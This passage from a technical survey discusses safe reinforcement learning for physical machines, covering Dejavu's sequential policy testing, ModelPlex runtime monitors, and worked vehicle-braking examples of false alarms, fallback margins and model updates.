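Importance sampling requires the old policy to choose its actions at random, with known probabilities, and to have some chance of taking every action the new policy might take. Most conventional controllers always give the same output in the same state, so an engineer would have to add noise and check that the controller is still safe. If an action filter sits between the policy and the machine, the engineer should record both the policy's action and the filter's output, and calculate the weights from the policy's action. The filter then counts as part of the machine,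 as long as it stays the same.

High-confidence policy improvement, which Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2015, turns such estimates into a safety test. It calculates a bound on the new policy's performance from the weighted records and deploys the policy only if the bound is good enough. Tangri and Calliess point out several weaknesses: the amount of data is fixed in advance, the exact versions of the bound are very cautious, and the guarantee covers only one test at a time. If 20 unsafe policies each have an independent 7.5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 79%.

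### Testing an unlimited series of policies

Dejavu, Tangri and Calliess's own method, is meant for a machine whose policy an engineer keeps replacing. Each round goes as follows:

1. Train a new policy in simulation, starting from the current one, with a penalty for acting differently from it. Then freeze it.
2. Calculate the weighted cost of every recorded run of the current policy.
3. Use these to calculate an upper bound on the new policy's expected cost on the machine.
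4. If the bound is within the cost limit, deploy the new policy and start a new set of records.
5. Otherwise, collect more runs of the current policy and check again. Give up when the data budget runs out, or earlier if the new policy seems unlikely to pass.

The bound comes from the kind of betting Chen and Weng use, but with bets against claims that the new policy's cost is high. The bound holds at every moment, so the engineer can check it after each batch of runs and deploy the policy as soon as it passes. After refusing a policy, the engineer can reuse the same records for the next one.

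The guarantee holds only if the new policy doesn't depend on those records. An engineer who trains on them, or uses them to pick the best of ten policies to test, loses the guarantee because the chosen policy may just happen to fit them. The guarantee is also lost if a policy's rejection influences the next policy before the machine has a new current policy.

An inaccurate simulator doesn't affect the guarantee. It produces worse policies, which need more data to pass or never pass at all.

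Tangri and Calliess divide a fixed error budget of 0.075 among successive tests to cover unlimited updates. In the simplest version, the tests get 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on of the budget. These fractions add up to 1, so the chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy is at most 0.075, however many tests there are. But later tests get tiny shares, so they need more data.

When a test passes, Dejavu therefore adds its share of the error budget to the next test's share. This doesn't increase the total risk, because a test that passes a safe policy has made no error and leaves its share unused, while passing an unsafe policy is already the error that the budget allows for. The first test gets 0.019, and the rest of the first half is held back for use after refusals. If the first test passes, the second gets 0.027, and the share rises towards 0.048 as long as every test passes.

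The first policy has no predecessor, so the engineer has to know it is safe or test it directly. Tangri and Calliess allow another 0.025 for an error in that test, which brings the total to 0.1.

### How Dejavu performed

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks, with 20 random seeds each. The tasks were the half-cheetah with its speed limit, the point robot that has to reach goals among hazards, and IcyLake, a four-by-four grid that an agent has to cross without stepping on icy tiles.

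Each task has a training simulator and a harsher one that stands in for the real environment. The half-cheetah and the point robot have stronger motors in the harsher version, and the point robot also responds one step late. On IcyLake, a move succeeds with probability 0.5 in training but 0.3 to 0.4 in the harsher version.

They compared Dejavu with three other methods:

- Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits how badly each update can break the constraint, trained directly in the "real" environment. It earned the most reward but frequently exceeded the cost limit.
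- SPiDR, which penalises disagreement between simulators, stayed safe but earned less than Dejavu.
- High-confidence policy improvement also stayed safe, but its policies barely improved.

Dejavu stayed within its error budget on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. But 20 seeds are too few to confirm a 10% error budget. Even if a task had no unsafe deployments across all 20 seeds, the probability of deploying an unsafe policy on that task could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

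The comparison with high-confidence policy improvement also doesn't show how much of Dejavu's advantage comes from its test. High-confidence policy improvement trained each new policy on 64 "real" episodes and tested it on 256 more. Dejavu trained each one on 4.1 million simulated steps and could collect up to 1,024 runs per test, or 4,096 on IcyLake. Giving both tests the same new policies would make the comparison fairer.

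By Tangri and Calliess's count, SPiDR needed the least "real" data because it used none for training. The count leaves out the runs in the "real" environment where they tried several weights for SPiDR's penalty in order to choose one. On a physical machine, some of those runs might have caused damage.

### Where the guarantee is weak

Dejavu guarantees only a limit on the expected discounted cost, which is the weakest of the safety claims in the first section. The half-cheetah's limit of 5 allows some speeding in every run. If the hazard is a concrete wall, an engineer could assign a cost of 1 to the first collision only and drop the discount, so that the expected cost equals the probability of a collision. But showing that this probability is below 1% would take at least 1,600 collision-free runs of the old policy, compared with 299 direct trials of the new one. The old policy's runs may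 add no expense if the machine is working anyway, but they would on an expensive prototype.

Testing a policy against the original cost limit also takes a lot of data. By Tangri and Calliess's formula, the first test on the half-cheetah needs over 420 runs on average to clear a policy that never incurs any cost, and about 1,060 to clear one whose true cost is 3. Testing the cost-free policy by running it directly would take about 150 runs with the same kind of bound. Over all its updates, Dejavu used an average of 9.6 million "real" steps on this task, which is more than five days of continuous running at 0.05 seconds per step.

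More seriously, the weights can become huge. A weight of 1.01 at each of 1,000 steps multiplies to about 21,000, so one recorded run could dominate the estimate. Dejavu prevents this by clipping the running product at about 2.7. The penalty for acting differently from the current policy is supposed to make clipping unnecessary, and the guarantee assumes that the product never reaches the clipping limit. If it does, clipping makes the estimated cost too low, which makes deploying an unsafe policy more likely.

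The assumption failed in the experiments. Unclipped weights average 1 at every step, but the clipped weights averaged 0.80 on the half-cheetah, 0.92 on the point robot and 0.98 on IcyLake. If the half-cheetah's average weight was 0.20 too low at every step, its estimated cost could be too low by up to 20, and its limit is 5. For the point robot, the possible error would be 8, equal to its limit. The real errors were probably much smaller, because errors that large require the costs to fall mainly in the clipped runs. But the theorem doesn't cover these tests as they were run, and the low violation rates are the better evidence that the policies were safe.

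An engineer can calculate the average clipped weight from the records, and should refuse any policy whose average is clearly below 1. Keeping each new policy closer to the old one raises the average but slows improvement. Dejavu therefore suits gradual changes to a working controller. It can't assess a completely new way of moving, because the old policy's records contain almost no examples of it.

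The guarantee also assumes that every run is independent, starts from the same distribution of states, and takes place on a machine that doesn't change. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that many systems run continuously without resets and change over time. This makes the promise of lifetime safety much weaker for a physical machine. A policy that correctly passed its test with new tyres may exceed its limit when they wear down. The error budget doesn't cover this failure, because it limits only mistakes in the tests.

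## Detecting in operation that the model no longer holds

Tests before deployment show only how a machine behaved under the tested conditions. Suppose a 20 kg vehicle's brakes can apply 80 N, so it slows at 4 m/s² on level ground, and its model assumes it can always slow at 3 m/s² or more. With a 6 kg load it slows at 3.1 m/s², and unloaded on a downhill slope of 1 in 10 it slows at 3.0 m/s². The model covers both cases. But when the vehicle carries the load down the slope, it slows at only 2.1 m/s², and the safety proof no longer applies.

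An engineer can test combinations of load and slope, but it is harder to schedule tests for worn brake pads, drained batteries, grease thickened by cold, or ground made slippery by rain. Other drivers can also break the traffic rules that a proof assumed they would follow. A runtime monitor therefore compares the machine's behavior with the model's predictions during use. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), monitoring scales to more complex systems than verification in advance, but its guarantees are weaker.

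### Turning a proof into a monitor

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) checks whether each step of a machine is one allowed by a model that a theorem prover has shown to be safe. Monitoring the safety requirement itself would be too late, because an alarm for touching a wall would sound only on impact. To build the monitor, the prover tries to show that the model can go from one measured state to the next, with the measurements left as variables. The conditions it cannot prove without their values become the monitor. These are ordinary inequalities, so the machine only has to insert its measurements. One monitor for a ground robot's controller needs 108 arithmetic, comparison and logical operations.

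The method produces three kinds of monitor:

- A model monitor compares the last two measured states and raises an alarm if the model can't explain the change.
- A controller monitor checks an action before it reaches the motors, much like an action filter.
- A prediction monitor checks whether the action could become unsafe before the next check if the machine deviates from the model by up to a stated bound.

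If the machine starts in a permitted state and every step passes the model monitor, every state measured so far is safe. The next state may still be unsafe. The prediction monitor therefore needs a bound on how far the machine can deviate from the model, because without one the machine could do anything between two measurements.

In a simulation by Mitsch and Platzer, a controller filled a water tank and chose a new flow every 2 seconds. The controller monitor blocked an unsafe flow at 4 seconds, before it took effect. At 12 seconds, extra water began to enter at 0.05 units per second, and the model monitor detected it only at 14 seconds. By then the tank held 0.1 units more than the model predicted. The fallback, which drains the tank, still prevented an overflow because the extra inflow was small.

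### A braking vehicle, worked by hand

Suppose the vehicle measures its speed v and its distance d from a wall every 0.1 seconds. After a time t of full braking, the new speed v⁺ and distance d⁺ must satisfy these inequalities, as long as the vehicle is still moving:

- 0 ≤ t ≤ 0.1
- v⁺ ≤ v − 3t
- d⁺ ≥ d − v·t + 1.5·t²

The vehicle is 2.0 m from the wall at 3.4 m/s, just under the filter's limit of 3.46 m/s, when it starts to brake. After 0.1 seconds, the model allows a speed of at most 3.10 m/s. With the load on the slope, the actual speed is 3.19 m/s, so the monitor raises an alarm. The vehicle is also closer to the wall than the model allows, but only by about 5 mm, which most distance sensors would miss.

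The alarm is correct but doesn't help, because the vehicle is already braking as hard as it can. It hits the wall at about 1.8 m/s.

Sensor noise delays the alarm further. If each speed reading can be wrong by 0.05 m/s, the monitor has to tolerate a difference of 0.1 m/s. The shortfall after one step is only 0.09 m/s, so the monitor might never detect it by comparing neighbouring readings. Comparing readings 0.3 seconds apart always detects it, but the vehicle has travelled 0.93 m by then. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to machines whose sensors don't reveal the full state.

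The spare distance that a fallback needs depends on what has gone wrong. Suppose the main brake fails completely, and a second brake on its own circuit can still achieve 3 m/s². If detecting the failure and switching brakes takes 0.2 seconds, the vehicle is safe only if

v²/6 + 0.2·v ≤ d

At 2.0 m from the wall, this lowers the speed limit from 3.46 to 2.92 m/s. The load and slope weaken the second brake's effect too, so the margin has to cover the whole stop at 2.1 m/s², which requires a limit of 2.90 m/s from the start.

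A hard stop in an open area at the start of each shift would reveal weak brakes before the vehicle has to stop near a wall, provided the vehicle carries its usual load and the test slope resembles the worst one on its route. Ordinary gentle braking won't reveal them, because a vehicle that can slow at only 2.1 m/s² still follows a command for 1 m/s² perfectly.

Predictive monitors are meant to warn sooner by forecasting the machine's behavior, sometimes with a learned model. But the forecasts can fail in the same unfamiliar conditions that the monitor is supposed to detect, as they did in the 2025 study of safety monitoring described earlier.

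### A monitor on a small robot

In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) put ModelPlex monitors on a GoPiGo3, a small wheeled robot with a laser distance sensor. They also proved that the program running on the robot performs the checks correctly, including how it rounds numbers. If rounding makes a result uncertain, the check counts as failed.

The robot started 75 cm from an obstacle and drove towards it at up to 25 cm/s, with about 0.2 seconds between checks. One of the two controllers was deliberately faulty and sped up near the obstacle. The monitor overrode it about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm short. In another test the obstacle moved towards the robot, which the model doesn't allow. The monitor detected this too, and the robot stopped before reaching the obstacle. The fallback isn't guaranteed to prevent a collision in that case, because a fast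 enough obstacle can hit a stopped robot.

Bohrer and colleagues report that the monitors didn't raise excessive false alarms, but they give no rate. One reason is that the model monitor doesn't require the robot to follow the model's exact path. It checks a looser condition taken from the safety proof:

d⁺ ≥ v·(0.22 − t)

Here v is the commanded speed and 0.22 seconds is the longest allowed time between checks. At 25 cm/s, the robot passes a check after 0.2 seconds if it is at least 0.5 cm from the obstacle. In open space, therefore, neither small nor large errors cause an alarm. A robot that moves at twice its commanded speed covers 10 cm between checks. It can go from 15.6 cm to 5.6 cm from the obstacle, pass the check, and then hit the obstacle before the next one. An engineer could use this loose condition to trigger stops and a tighter one to give early warnings.

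*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies the idea to much larger software, connecting a verified model to the controller in Autoware, a software system for self-driving vehicles. If part of a drive meets all the monitoring conditions, the vehicle should get close to its next waypoint. Experiments with simulated vehicles examine how much error the conditions must tolerate to fit Autoware's actual behavior. Because these vehicles are simulated, the small robot is still the more direct evidence that such monitors work on hardware.

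### Learning after the model fails

Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, use the monitors during training. The learner may choose only actions that the controller monitor allows, unless the model monitor fails, in which case it may choose any action. They argue that a list of safe actions is no longer justified once the model behind it is wrong, and that the list may leave out the action that would help.

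They prove that the learner stays safe as long as the model is accurate. To test this, they trained a simulated car to follow another car, then ran the resulting policy from 12,848 starting states where a crash was avoidable. The results after 100,000 training steps were:

| Training | Crashed | Fell too far behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Without monitors | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

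The monitors prevented every crash, as the theorem predicts, but the monitored policy fell behind and lost the other car from 96% of the starting states. The paper's text describes the monitored policy as falling behind less often, which contradicts its figures. The unmonitored policy is also a weak comparison, since it crashed from more than 80% of them and barely improved with training.

In a second experiment, the distance between the cars had a 5% chance of suddenly changing by 2 units, a change the model doesn't allow. The monitored policy crashed from 5 starting states, and the unmonitored policy crashed from 10,561.

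Fulton and Platzer also tried rewarding the learner for moving the system back toward states the model describes well. To do this, they turned the monitor's yes-or-no conditions into a measure of how far the system is from those states. For the braking vehicle, this distance could be the 0.09 m/s by which its speed exceeds the model's limit. With the largest disturbances, the number of starting states that led to a crash fell from 41 to 34. With smaller disturbances, it fell from 18 to 16 and from 3 to 2. They report no repeated training runs, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

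Letting a learner try any action after the model fails makes sense in a simulator, but on a real vehicle with failing brakes it makes more sense to use a fallback, perhaps one learned in simulation with this kind of reward.

### Keeping several candidate models

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts with several models, each with its own safety proof and monitors. The algorithm deletes any model that an observation contradicts. At each step, the learner may take only actions that are safe under every remaining model.

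Suppose three candidate models put the vehicle's full braking deceleration at 1.5, 3.0 and 4.5 m/s², each give or take 0.3. At first, the speed limit has to be based on the weakest possible braking, 1.2 m/s², which gives 2.19 m/s at 2.0 m from the wall. A short, hard braking test then measures 3.1 m/s². Only the middle model fits this result, and its weakest braking is 2.7 m/s², so the limit at the same distance rises to 3.29 m/s.

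An active version of the algorithm favours actions whose outcomes can distinguish the models, such as this braking test. If every state has an action that is safe under all the models and would reveal that a given model is wrong, the algorithm eventually deletes that model with probability 1.

An engineer can create candidate models by changing an existing model, for example by adding a disturbance or letting a fixed obstacle move. Fulton and Platzer change the controller's conditions and the proof along with the equations, so every new model comes with a valid proof. They recommend creating the models before deployment because the computation is slow.

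The main test was another car-following task, in which an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration and could change between training episodes. Over 1,000 episodes, the new method had no crashes, compared with 204 for the 2018 method, and earned more reward.

The safety theorem assumes that the true model is among the candidates, as it was in the tests. If it isn't, one danger is that the algorithm keeps wrong models because no data has contradicted them yet. Suppose the vehicle is on black ice and can slow at only 0.8 m/s². All three candidate models remain until it brakes hard, so the algorithm allows 2.19 m/s at 2.0 m from the wall, even though the vehicle needs 3 m to stop from that speed.

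The other danger is that observations rule out every model. The published algorithm allows any action that is safe under all the remaining models, and with no models left, every action meets that condition. The vehicle could then accelerate towards the wall. The program needs an extra rule that triggers the fallback when no models remain.

The algorithm can also delete a model that the vehicle will need later. After the braking test on a wet road, for example, the model for snow is gone if the vehicle later reaches snow. Fulton and Platzer restore all the models whenever a new subtask begins, such as when a car leaves an intersection and approaches a crosswalk. A vehicle on changing ground would need to restore them more often and drive cautiously each time.

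### False alarms

If a model covers 98% of half-second test cases, a monitor that checks every half second will raise an alarm every 25 seconds on average, even if the machine has not changed. The algorithm with several candidate models would delete a correct model of this kind in the same average time.

Mitsch and Platzer warn that monitors for exact models trigger the fallback rather often, so they add the expected sensor errors, clock drift and disturbances to the model. The equivalent for a fitted model is higher coverage, which takes a lot of data. To keep the expected number of false alarms to one per eight-hour shift, the model must fail to cover at most one test case in 57,600. With seven scaling factors, showing this with the first coverage bound would require about 400,000 independent test cases, or 56 hours of recordings.

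Another option is to wait for several alarms. If the monitor reacts only to three or more failures in a block of ten test cases, false alarms fall to about one every 96 minutes, assuming that failures are independent. Failures tend to bunch together, however, which would make false alarms more frequent. If a fault makes half of the test cases fail, the monitor still detects it in 95% of blocks. But a block lasts 5 seconds, in which a vehicle moving at 3 m/s travels 15 m.

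A sensible compromise is to keep the first response mild. A single failure could slow the vehicle, and repeated failures could stop it until someone has inspected it. Near a wall, a single failure should be enough to stop it.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends writing down, for each monitored assumption, the signal and its update rate, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who is responsible. It also recommends watching for gradual decline, such as an action filter that intervenes more and more often. Monitors can fail too, for example from old data, a wrong threshold, or so many alerts that people ignore them. The machine therefore needs some onboard protection that still works when a remote monitor fails.

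### Updating the model

Frequent alarms usually mean that the model needs revising. The update method of Lützow and colleagues, described earlier, lets the engineer choose how much of the old uncertainty set to keep, depending on whether the machine has changed. The brakes of the loaded vehicle on the slope work as before, so the engineer lowers the worst-case deceleration to 2.1 m/s² and keeps everything the model already covered. If the vehicle gets new brake pads, the old recordings no longer describe its brakes, so the set can shrink in some directions as well as grow in others.

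Worn pads are more difficult because an automatic update would fit the model to each weaker stop, and the alarms would end while the brakes continued to fail. The engineer should therefore set a minimum deceleration, such as 2 m/s², below which the vehicle goes in for repair instead of getting a new model.

Any update that enlarges the uncertainty requires a new safety proof and matching changes to the filter and monitors. After a change to the machine, the coverage bound does not hold again until the engineer has recorded enough new test cases. With seven scaling factors, an expected coverage of 95% requires 139 of them, and they have to come from ordinary operation, not only from the moments after an alarm. In the meantime, the vehicle can run at a lower speed or behind a barrier.
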